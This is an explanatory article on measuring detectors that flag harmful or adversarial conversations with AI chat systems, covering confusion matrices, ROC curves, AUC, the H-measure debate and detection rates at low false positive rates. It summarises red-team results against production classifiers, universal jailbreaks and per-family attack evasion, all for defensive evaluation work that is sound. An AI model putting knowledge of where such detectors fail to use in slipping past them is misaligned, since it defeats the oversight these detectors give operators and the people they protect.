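# ROC Curves, AUC and Degradation Measures for Detectors of Harmful AI Conversations

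## How a harm detector makes decisions and errors

A harm detector is a classifier that scores a message, an exchange or a whole conversation with an AI chat system for harmful or adversarial content. Companies run these detectors alongside their language models because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will still answer some of them. Google DeepMind uses them on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic uses them on its Claude models to catch requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When a detector flags something, the operator may refuse the request, run a slower and more careful check on the conversation, or send it to a human reviewer.

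A detector can miss an attack or flag someone who meant no harm. Measuring its performance starts with counting both kinds of error on conversations whose correct labels are already known.

### What a detector reads and what it returns

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed published detectors and sorted them by when they act. Some read the user's prompt before the language model receives it, some read the model's internal states while it runs, and some read the reply. Detectors also differ in scope, from single tokens (words or pieces of words) to a whole prompt or reply to the full session.

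A reply can look harmless alone but plainly harmful next to the prompt that produced it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced Anthropic's separate detectors for prompts and replies with one that checks the growing reply together with its prompt. Testers trying to defeat the detectors found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries under the old arrangement and 2 in 226,000 under the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but the old rate would have produced only about four failures in 226,000 queries, so luck could account for much of the difference.

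Most detectors are one of three kinds. A text classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to output a harm score. One way to build one is to replace a language model's final layer, which predicts the next word, with a classification layer and then retrain the whole model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used this method for comparison in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*.

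A prompted language model is a general-purpose model with written instructions to say whether a text is harmful. It needs no further training, but by default it outputs only a yes or no. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used Gemini models this way in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* and used the yes-or-no answers directly. McKenzie and colleagues got a score from the same kind of detector. They gave the model the text with two possible continuations, one calling it high-stakes and the other low-stakes. The score is p₁ / (p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the model assigned to the high-stakes and low-stakes continuations.

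An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states instead of its text. For every token the model computes a long list of numbers, x. The simplest probe multiplies each list by a list of learned weights, w, and averages the results over the n tokens:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

A standard function then maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Averaging is only one way to combine the tokens, and it can fail badly on long conversations. Since the model already computes its internal states, running a probe takes almost no extra compute. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about a million times less compute than language models that detected about as well.

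Operators also use different kinds of detectors in sequence. In Anthropic's production system, a probe reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a text classifier. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted combination of the two outputs. An evaluation of the probe alone would therefore not measure how the full system performs for its users.

### Score, threshold and the four outcomes

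In these measurements, an attack is an input the detector should flag, and a benign input is one it should let through. Whoever labels the test data decides which is which, and researchers use different criteria. McKenzie and colleagues want the detector to flag "high-stakes" interactions, which can include a worried patient asking for medical advice. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, count published attack prompts as attacks, whether or not the language model would have given a harmful answer. Detection rates from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

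The score is the detector's output for an input, and the threshold is the score at or above which the detector flags it. With two possible truths and two possible decisions there are four outcomes. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 conversations, 200 of them attacks, and the threshold is 0.6:

| | Attack | Benign input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 true positives (TP) | 40 false positives (FP) | 190 |
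| Let through | 50 false negatives (FN) | 760 true negatives (TN) | 810 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Five measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of attacks that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 150 / 200 = 75% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of attacks that it misses | FN / (TP + FN) | 50 / 200 = 25% |
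| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of benign inputs that it flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 40 / 800 = 5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged inputs that are attacks | TP / (TP + FP) | 150 / 190 = 79% |
| Prevalence | Share of all inputs that are attacks | (TP + FN) / all | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |

The FPR is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags, though people often mistake it for the share of flags that are wrong. In this example the FPR is 5%, but 40 of the 190 flags are wrong, which is 21%. Precision is the share of flags that a reviewer would find to be correct, and it falls as attacks become rarer.

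A detector's operating point is its TPR and FPR at the threshold in use, here 75% and 5%. Recall and sensitivity are other names for the TPR, and specificity is one minus the FPR. Wang and colleagues use "pass guardrail rate" for the FNR, the share of attacks that a detector lets through. Their "attack success rate" counts an attack only if the detector lets it through and the language model then produces something harmful. This rate can therefore be low even with a poor detector, if the language model is well trained.

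### Why moving the threshold trades one error for the other

The counts above depend on where the threshold sits. Here are the scores of the same 1,000 conversations, in bands that include their lower limit:

| Score | Benign inputs | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 8 | 90 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 32 | 60 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 30 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 180 | 14 |
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 480 | 6 |

Most benign inputs score low and most attacks score high, but every score band contains some of both. A threshold is a horizontal line through this table, and the detector flags all inputs above it, both benign inputs and attacks.

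| Threshold | Attacks flagged (TPR) | Benign inputs flagged (FPR) | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90 (45%) | 8 (1%) | 110 |
| 0.6 | 150 (75%) | 40 (5%) | 50 |
| 0.4 | 180 (90%) | 140 (17.5%) | 20 |
| 0.2 | 194 (97%) | 320 (40%) | 6 |

Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 flags 32 fewer benign users but misses 60 more attacks. Lowering it to 0.4 instead catches 30 more attacks but raises 100 more false alarms. Moving the threshold cannot reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. Reducing both requires changing the scores so that the distributions for attacks and benign users lie further apart.

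The overlap comes partly from weak detectors and partly from the inputs. Kramár and colleagues found that a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of short benign coding prompts, but 14.09% of short benign security questions that superficially resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach. In biology, even the correct label can be uncertain. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (2026) describes a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus. Such work can have a legitimate purpose, and Anthropic could not establish what the researchers it blocked intended. If a legitimate scientist and a would-be weapon maker send the same words, a detector whose only input is those words must give both the same score.

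Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page that uses spam filters as its example, advises against the obvious threshold of 0.5 when one type of error is worse than the other or when one class is rare. A common way to choose a threshold is to decide what FPR is tolerable, score a collection of benign inputs, and put the threshold where only that share of them would be flagged. With a limit of 5%, the detector above may flag 40 of its 800 benign inputs, which gives a threshold of 0.6. Many papers call this step calibration, but "threshold setting" avoids confusion with probability calibration, which concerns whether events given a probability of 0.7 happen seven times in ten.

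### What each error costs

When a detector misses an attack, someone may get harmful help, and the false negative rate (FNR) alone can understate the damage. Cunningham and colleagues worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on most questions in a dangerous subject. If the few misses in a test all come from one such attack, anyone who learns of it can reuse it to get past the detector reliably, even if the test's FNR is only 1%.

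False alarms affect the many ordinary users in live traffic. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the production system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of queries, while the first published version had refused 0.38%. That is 500 refusals per million queries, compared with 3,800. Both figures include correct flags as well as false alarms, because nobody knows the right answer for each live query. But when attacks are rare, the share of all traffic that a detector flags is approximately an upper limit on its FPR.

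User complaints can show who is affected by false alarms, but not how often false alarms occur, because nobody counts the users who had no trouble. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it expected fewer than 5% of sessions to trigger a switch to a weaker model. Within hours, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), users were reporting large numbers of false alarms, and the immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that standard cancer terminology had set off the safeguards.

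Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates. The false positive rate on ordinary prompts has a weight of 50, the false negative rate has a weight of 5, and the false positive rate on benign security questions has a weight of 2. These weights reflect their judgement that a detector should almost never flag an ordinary user, but can occasionally flag a benign question that looks like an attack. The best threshold depends on the weights. In the example above, if the FPR has ten times the weight of the FNR, 0.8 is the best of the four thresholds (10 × 1 + 55 = 65, against 75 for a threshold of 0.6). If the weights are equal, 0.4 is best, and if the FNR has ten times the weight of the FPR, 0.2 is best.

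The seriousness of a false alarm also depends on what the flag triggers. At an FPR of 1%, the best probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught 43% of high-stakes interactions and their best language model caught 55%. They concluded that neither probes nor most of the language models they tried were suitable for use alone where a false positive directly affects a user. As a first filter, where a flag leads only to a second check, the same probe could run at a far higher FPR and catch many more high-stakes interactions, because a false positive would use some extra computation without the user noticing.

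### Ranking and the operating point

Metrics for a harm detector measure either how well its scores rank attacks above benign inputs, regardless of threshold, or how well it performs at the threshold in use. The ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR at every threshold, and the area under it (AUC, or AUROC) measure ranking. An AUC of 1 means that every attack scores higher than every benign input, while random scores would give 0.5. TPR, FPR and precision measure performance at the threshold in use.

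A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks at a given threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues tested several detectors on twelve attack families (groups of attack prompts built by the same general method), with thresholds set for an FPR of 5%. One detector, MTK, reads the internal states of a language model. On Meta's Llama-2 model, it reached an AUC of 0.942 for one family but caught only 11.4% of that family's prompts. Those prompts scored higher than nearly all the benign ones but just below the threshold. When the measured FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, the share caught rose from 11.4% to 100%. A simple probe on the newer Llama-3 caught none of the same family's prompts, and its AUC of 0.586 shows that it barely distinguished them from benign prompts. Lowering the threshold slightly would let MTK catch these attacks, if the operator can accept the extra false alarms, but the probe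 would need better scores.

A detector that returns only yes or no has a single operating point and doesn't rank conversations. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% of short attacks and flagged 14.09% of the benign security questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same instructions, missed 16.01% and flagged 6.71%. These error rates aren't enough to tell whether Pro is worse at recognising attacks or only has a higher threshold for answering yes.

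## The ROC curve and the area under it

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows all of a detector's operating points in one plot, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. The area under it reduces the plot to a single number.

### Building the curve from ten scores

Suppose a test set has five attacks, with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, and five benign inputs, with scores of 0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The threshold starts above every score, so the detector flags nothing, and then moves down past one score at a time. Each attack it passes raises the TPR by a fifth and moves the curve up one step, while each benign input raises the FPR by a fifth and moves the curve one step to the right.

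| Threshold | Newly flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Attack | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Attack | 40% | 0% |
| 0.80 | Benign input | 40% | 20% |
| 0.70 | Attack | 60% | 20% |
| 0.60 | Attack | 80% | 20% |
| 0.50 | Benign input | 80% | 40% |
| 0.40 | Attack | 100% | 40% |
| 0.30 | Benign input | 100% | 60% |
| 0.20 | Benign input | 100% | 80% |
| 0.10 | Benign input | 100% | 100% |

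Every ROC curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the detector flags nothing, to the top right corner, where it flags everything. This detector catches only two of the five attacks without a false alarm, because one benign input scores 0.80. It has to flag two benign inputs to catch all five attacks.

The area under the curve consists of five columns, one for each benign input. Each column is 1/5 wide, and its height is the TPR when the threshold passes that input. The heights are 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is 4.2 / 5 = 0.84.

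### Why the area is a probability

There are 25 ways to pair one of the five attacks with one of the five benign inputs. In this table, a 1 means that the attack has the higher score and a 0 means that the benign input does:

| | Benign 0.80 | Benign 0.50 | Benign 0.30 | Benign 0.20 | Benign 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack 0.70 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
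| Attack 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table has the same shape as the plot. The ROC curve runs along the border between the zeros and the ones, and the 21 ones fill the area beneath it, which is again 21 / 25 = 0.84. This holds for a test set of any size, because the height of each column is the share of attacks that score above that benign input, so adding up the columns counts the pairs in which the attack scores higher. The AUC is therefore the probability that a randomly drawn attack scores higher than a randomly drawn benign input.

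A tied pair counts as half. If the benign input at 0.50 had scored 0.60 instead, the threshold would pass it and the attack at 0.60 together. The curve would move diagonally and cut that pair's cell in half, giving an AUC of 20.5 / 25 = 0.82. A program that put the attack first in every tie would report 0.84, and one that put the benign input first would report 0.80. The handling of ties matters most for detectors with few possible scores, such as a language model that rates harm from 1 to 10.

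The general formula is:

AUC = P(attack score > benign score) + ½ P(attack score = benign score)

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces the count of pairs to Wilcoxon in 1945 and to Mann and Whitney in 1947, who developed it as a test of whether one group's values tend to be larger than another's. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) connected the count to the ROC curve for medical diagnosis, where each pair was a diseased and a non-diseased patient. Some fields instead report the Gini coefficient, 2 × AUC − 1, which is 0.68 here. A test set that contains only attacks has no pairs and therefore no AUC.

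When a detector scores several kinds of harm separately, pooling the scores can also rank a harmful conversation below a benign one. Suppose a cyberattack scores 0.9 and a benign coding question 0.8 on the cyber scale, while a biological attack scores 0.3 and a benign biology question 0.2 on the biology scale. Each scale has an AUC of 1. Pooling the four scores gives an AUC of 0.75, because the biological attack scores below the coding question, which puts one of the four harmful-benign pairs in the wrong order. The pooled AUC is relevant if the operator applies a single threshold to all the scores, and the separate AUCs are relevant if each scale has its own threshold.

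### Values of 1, 0.5 and below

An AUC of 1 means that some threshold catches every attack without a false alarm. Random scores have an expected AUC of 0.5, which researchers can use to check their own experiments. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) built a detector for tampering with a surgical robot's data, and made the tampered examples artificially. To check that the detector wasn't picking up a side effect of how they made the examples, they tested it with the size of the tampering set to zero, with the altered data restored, and with the labels shuffled. The AUCs were 0.503, 0.506 and 0.506, close to the 0.5 expected when there is nothing to detect.

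An AUC below 0.5 means that attacks tend to score lower than benign inputs. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, points out that swapping the predictions then gives an area above 0.5, so an AUC of 0.2 would become 0.8. But the swapped detector is not the one under test, which would have flagged benign users more readily than attackers if deployed.

Choosing the direction after seeing the test labels also inflates results. According to *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* (2018), the AUC of a worthless detector is roughly normally distributed around 0.5, with variance (m + n + 1) / (12mn) for m attacks and n benign inputs. With 20 of each, the standard deviation is 0.092, so about one worthless detector in seven would have an AUC below 0.40. Someone who reversed the direction whenever the AUC fell below 0.5 would report an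 average AUC of about 0.57 for worthless detectors.

A researcher can choose the score's direction on training data and keep it fixed for the test, but should never flip it for a single attack family, because the operator doesn't know which family an incoming prompt belongs to. A detector with an AUC of 0.9 on most families and 0.2 on one has a weakness that the report should show.

### What leaves the AUC unchanged

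The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Any strictly increasing transformation, meaning one that always gives a higher result for a higher score, leaves it the same. Squaring the ten scores above turns 0.95 into 0.9025 and 0.10 into 0.01, but the order stays the same and the AUC is still 0.84. The performance at a given threshold can change a great deal:

| Scores | AUC | TPR at threshold 0.5 | FPR at threshold 0.5 |
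|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 80% | 40% |
| Squared | 0.84 | 40% | 20% |
| Divided by ten | 0.84 | 0% | 0% |

The AUC therefore doesn't show whether a threshold is well placed or whether the scores are calibrated probabilities. Dividing accurate probabilities by ten, for example, would understate every risk tenfold but leave the AUC unchanged. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, warn that a poorly calibrated detector can rank attacks correctly on average and still score many of them below a cautious operator's threshold. Rounding can change the AUC because it is not strictly increasing and can give two different scores the same value.

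Changing the prevalence also leaves the AUC unchanged, provided that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. If the test set held 100 copies of each benign input, the FPR at every threshold would stay the same, and so would the curve. At a threshold of 0.6, however, the detector would flag 100 benign inputs along with four attacks, so its precision would fall from 80% to about 4%. In practice, the score distributions often change too. If the added benign inputs were security questions that resemble attacks, instead of copies, they would probably score higher, which would reduce the AUC.

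### Detectors that return only yes or no

A yes-or-no detector gives a single point on the plot. Joining it to the two corners with straight lines encloses an area of:

(TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

The pairwise count gives the same result. A pair counts as 1 if the detector flags the attack and lets the benign input through, and as ½ if it makes the same decision about both. That result is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of benign inputs let through. *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) calls this average macro-accuracy, and others call it balanced accuracy.

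The straight lines show which operating points the operator can reach without any further information about which inputs are dangerous. If the operator ignores a random half of the flags, both the TPR and the FPR halve, and the operating point moves halfway to the bottom left corner. If the operator instead flags some of the remaining inputs at random, the point moves towards the top right corner.

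A scored detector does have that information, so the two kinds of area are not comparable. The ten-score detector has an AUC of 0.84. If it returned only its decisions at a threshold of 0.6, its TPR would be 80% and its FPR 20%, and the area would be 0.80. At a threshold of 0.9, the area would be 0.70. These areas are lower only because the evaluator has discarded the scores.

The single area also doesn't show the balance between the two errors. The error rates that Kramár and colleagues measured on short attacks and benign security questions give an area of 0.887 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.886 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet Pro missed nearly twice as many attacks and Flash raised about twice as many false alarms. A better way to compare a yes-or-no detector with a scored one is to set the scored detector's threshold so that both have the same FPR, then compare their TPRs. Alternatively, the evaluator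 can get a score from the language model, as McKenzie and colleagues did using the probabilities of two continuations.

### How far apart the scores are

A simple model shows how much separation a given AUC represents. Suppose that attack scores and benign scores each follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same standard deviation, and that the two means lie d standard deviations apart. Subtract a random benign score from a random attack score. The difference is also normally distributed, with mean d and standard deviation √2. The AUC is the probability that the difference is above zero:

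AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Distance between means, d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

Each equal increase in separation raises AUC by less than the one before. Improving a detector's AUC from 0.98 to 0.99 takes about 0.39 standard deviations of extra separation. The same increase would raise a detector that is no better than chance from 0.50 to 0.61. Small differences between AUCs close to 1 can therefore reflect real differences between detectors, if the test set is large enough to measure them.

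*Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019) describes normal distributions as a common choice for modelling scores. Scores between 0 and 1 can't follow a normal distribution exactly, but that alone is not a serious problem, since a transformation can stretch the scale without changing the AUC. The model fails when the two distributions have different shapes. For example, the MTK detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.942 on one attack family. Under the model, it would have caught about 73% of those attacks, but it caught 11.4%.

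### The case for the AUC

*The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve...* (Bradley, 1997) was an early study of the AUC as a way to judge machine-learning methods. In *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) estimated that by 2012 more than 6,000 scientific papers a year were using the AUC.

The main advantage of the AUC is that it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Researchers with the same scores and labels will get the same AUC, and nobody can improve a result by picking a favorable threshold. The AUC also uses every pair of an attack and a benign input, so it changes whenever an attack's score moves past a benign input's score, whereas the TPR at a threshold changes only when an attack's score crosses that threshold.

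The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare detectors with different scales, such as a probe with unbounded outputs and a text classifier with outputs between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues chose it for a similar reason: they wanted to know how small a disturbance their detector could pick up with different signals and kinds of tampering, and separate thresholds would have confused the comparison. They also warn that the AUC "is not a deployment figure", because a few clean examples with very high scores can force the threshold up while hardly changing the area.

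Two detectors with the same AUC can have very different curves. Detector 1 is the ten-score detector above. Detector 2 ranks four attacks at the top, then four benign inputs, then the last attack and the last benign input. The attack again scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so Detector 2's AUC is also 0.84. Detector 2 catches four attacks with no false alarms, while Detector 1 catches two. But to catch all five attacks, Detector 2 must flag four benign inputs, while Detector 1 flags two. The curves cross, so which detector is better depends on the part of the curve the operator will use.

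ROC curves often cross. Hand cites a 1998 comparison by Provost and colleagues of a variety of classifiers on ten datasets. Only one dataset had a classifier whose curve was best throughout.

### Hand's objection

Hand regards crossing curves as a well-known weakness and argues that the AUC has a deeper one. Let c be the cost of a false alarm and 1 − c the cost of a missed attack. The average cost per input is then:

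loss = c × (1 − prevalence) × FPR + (1 − c) × prevalence × FNR

For each value of c, some threshold minimizes this loss. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold is c. An input with probability q of being an attack has an expected loss of c × (1 − q) if the detector flags it and (1 − c) × q if the detector lets it through. Flagging gives the smaller expected loss whenever q is greater than c.

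The evaluator usually doesn't know c, but can average the smallest possible loss over a range of values of c, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Hand showed that the AUC amounts to such an average. If the weight on each value of c is the share of all inputs to which the detector gives that score, the average loss equals 2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − AUC).

This makes the weights depend on the detector. If one detector gives most inputs a probability near 0.1, its AUC mostly reflects situations where a missed attack is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If another gives most inputs a probability near 0.5, its AUC mostly reflects situations where the two errors are equally bad. But the harm from a missed attack doesn't depend on which detector missed it. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then calling the person with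 the larger number taller. He later learned that Hilden had made a similar criticism in 1991.

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights on c for every detector. It is:

H = 1 − L / L_max

L is the average of the smallest possible losses, and L_max is that average for a detector whose scores don't separate the classes. H is therefore the fraction of the avoidable loss that a detector removes. Hand proposed default weights proportional to c × (1 − c), which are highest when the two errors are equally serious and fall to zero as c approaches 0 or 1.

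With these weights and equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs, Detector 1 has an H of 0.54 and Detector 2 has an H of 0.70, although their AUCs are identical. Detector 2 does better over most of the range of relative severities of the two errors. Detector 1 does better if a missed attack is more than twice as bad as a false alarm, since it can catch every attack with fewer false alarms. An operator who knows that missed attacks are much worse than false alarms should therefore use different weights, as Hand recommends whenever such knowledge is available.

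Treating both errors equally is hard to defend when attacks are rare. In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), Hand and Anagnostopoulos replaced the default for such cases with asymmetric weights. In the later version they recommend, the weights peak where c equals the prevalence. If 1% of inputs are attacks, the greatest weight falls where a missed attack is treated as 99 times as serious as a false alarm. H therefore requires an estimate of prevalence, which the AUC does not.

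### The replies

Flach and colleagues accept Hand's algebra but reject his assumption that the operator always uses the best threshold. Many users won't know how to find it, and the best threshold on one set of data may not be the best on the next. They suppose instead that the operator picks a random input from the test set and uses its score as the threshold, regardless of cost. If all values of c are equally likely and both classes have equal weight, the expected loss is:

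(1 − AUC) / 2 + 1/4

The formula is the same for every detector, so Hand's inconsistency disappears on this interpretation. Even a perfect ranking has a loss of 1/4, because many of the random thresholds are bad. Flach and colleagues also found that the H-measure is a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and that its default weights are at least as arbitrary as equal weights. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) also calls Hand's assumptions arbitrary.

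Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, extended the argument to several ways of setting a threshold. They compared two models on the same data. One was a naive Bayes model, which combines pieces of evidence as if they were independent, and the other was a decision tree, which applies a series of tests. Their results include the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and expected losses, which assume that all values of c are equally likely.

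| Measure | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.791 | 0.671 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Expected loss, threshold fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Expected loss, threshold set from the costs | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Expected loss, share of inputs flagged set from the costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model ranks inputs better but gives worse probabilities. It has the higher loss when the operator treats its scores as probabilities, and the lower loss when the operator uses only their order and chooses what share of inputs to flag. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proved that the AUC matches the expected loss when the operator chooses that share. They conclude that the AUC is a sound measure for operators who set thresholds this way, and that readers who thought Hand had shown it to be fundamentally flawed had misunderstood him.

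Hand and Anagnostopoulos had reached a similar conclusion about screening, where an organisation can investigate only a certain share of cases. In *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (2021), they also agree that Flach and colleagues' interpretation is coherent, and that the AUC is a valid measure of how well scores separate two classes. They still dispute the hidden assumption that every position in the ranking is equally likely to be the threshold. Their example is a disease that affects about one person in two million. Nobody screening for it would flag 90% of the population, but the AUC gives that possibility the same weight as any other.

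The same problem arises with harm detectors. The AUC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0% to 100%, so 95% of that range lies above an FPR of 5%. Few operators could tolerate so many false alarms, even from a first filter like the probe in Anthropic's production system. The AUC is still useful for checking whether a detector separates attacks from benign inputs, especially during development, before anyone has chosen a threshold. Once the operator knows what share of inputs the detector can flag, Hand and Anagnostopoulos instead recommend measures based on the counts at the corresponding threshold.

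## Detection at low false positive rates

A public chat service can use only the far left of the ROC curve. If it handles ten million benign conversations a day, a detector with an FPR of 10% would flag a million of them, compared with 100,000 at 1% and 10,000 at 0.1%. Anthropic's production system flagged 0.05% of queries in its trial. On an ROC plot ten centimetres wide, the range from 0% to 0.1% takes up a tenth of a millimetre.

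The AUC hardly depends on the part of the ROC curve at low FPRs. A detector that catches nothing at an FPR of 1% can still have an AUC of 0.99, because it can catch every attack at all higher FPRs. In general, a detector that catches a share t of attacks at an FPR of α can have an AUC as high as 1 − α(1 − t).

### TPR at a fixed FPR

The simplest alternative is to choose an FPR the operator can accept, set the threshold to match it, and report the TPR there. The result is often written TPR@1%FPR or similar. With 1,000 benign test inputs and a limit of 1%, the threshold goes just above the eleventh-highest benign score.

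Like the AUC, the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of the scores and not on prevalence, but someone has to choose the false positive rate.

Much of the current case in machine learning for measuring detection at low false positive rates comes from a privacy paper, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021). In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. The attacker runs the classifier, and a true positive is a training record that it correctly identifies.

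Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical tools. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first breaches anyone's privacy, even though its AUC is barely above 0.5.

A real tool had a similar problem. It guesses that a picture was in a model's training data if the model classifies it with little error. On a test set of 25,000 training pictures and 25,000 others, it was right 60% of the time. But of the 1% of pictures with the smallest errors, which the tool rates most likely to be training pictures, only 48% were. It did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. The tool was good at recognising pictures that were not in the training data, which is of little use to an attacker.

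Carlini and colleagues noted that designing for low FPRs was already typical in many areas of computer security. They recommended reporting the TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1%, and plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic scales, where the range from 0.01% to 0.1% is as wide as the range from 10% to 100%. *LeakBoost* (2026), a later paper on membership inference, says that recent work conventionally focuses on low FPRs, and it treats the AUC as supplementary.

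Only part of this argument applies to harm detectors. The high-FPR part of the curve is unusable for both privacy attacks and harm detection. But a privacy attacker can do damage with a few certain identifications and loses little by missing the rest. A harm detector that caught 0.1% of attacks with certainty would be nearly worthless, because the other 99.9% would get through.

### What a given AUC implies

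The normal model from the previous section, with means d standard deviations apart, also gives the TPR at any FPR:

TPR = Φ(d − z)

Here z is the height of the threshold above the benign mean, in standard deviations. An FPR of 1% requires z = 2.33. An AUC of 0.95 means d is also 2.33, so the threshold is at the mean of the attack scores and the detector catches half of the attacks.

| AUC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
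|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

With real scores, the TPR at a low FPR can be much lower or much higher than the normal model predicts from the AUC. Suppose that every prompt in an attack family gets the same score, which is higher than 94% of benign scores. The AUC for that family is 0.94, but the TPR is zero at any FPR below 6% and 100% at any FPR above it. Now suppose that half of the attacks are obvious and the other half look exactly like benign inputs. The AUC is only 0.75, but the detector catches about half of the attacks at any low FPR, whereas the normal model would predict a TPR of 9% at an FPR of 1%.

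Detectors of AI-written text show a departure of the second kind. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) tested seven detectors on seven tasks, some of them multilingual. The best detector, Binoculars, had an AUC of 0.849 and caught 58% of AI-written texts at an FPR of 1%, three times what the normal model gives. LogRank had an AUC of 0.776 and caught 9%, close to the model's 11%. Across tasks, detectors and language models, AUC correlated most strongly with the TPR at FPRs between 40% and 60%, and more weakly with the TPR at the low FPRs that matter for this use.

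### Partial AUC

The partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve between two chosen FPRs, usually zero and some limit β. Dividing this area by β gives the average TPR over that range. This average is also the probability that a random attack scores higher than a benign input drawn at random from the top-scoring fraction β, so the easy benign inputs, which score lower, don't affect it.

The raw area is hard to interpret because its maximum is β. McClish proposed a standardised version, which Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, built into a widely applicable software package for ROC analysis:

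standardised partial AUC = ½ × [1 + (pAUC − β²/2) / (β − β²/2)]

The term β²/2 is the partial area for random scores, and β is the partial area for a perfect detector. The result is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect detector, whatever the range.

The two detectors in the previous section both had an AUC of 0.84. Up to an FPR of 20%, Detector 1 catches 40% of attacks and Detector 2 catches 80%, so their partial areas are 0.08 and 0.16. The standardised partial areas are 0.67 and 0.89, a clear difference.

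A standardised partial AUC can make a detector look better than it is, because random scores already give 0.5. For example, an average TPR of 50% over FPRs up to 1% gives a standardised value of 0.75. The average TPR is easier to understand.

The partial AUC also has the AUC's problem on a smaller scale, because it weights every FPR in its range equally. If the range is 0% to 10%, nine-tenths of the weight falls above 1%.

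### Log-space AUROC

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 post by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, plots the TPR against the logarithm of the FPR, from 0.1% to 10%, and measures the area under that curve. They chose this measure because they considered the ordinary AUC unreliable at low FPRs and the TPR at any single FPR too noisy. The logarithmic scale gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%.

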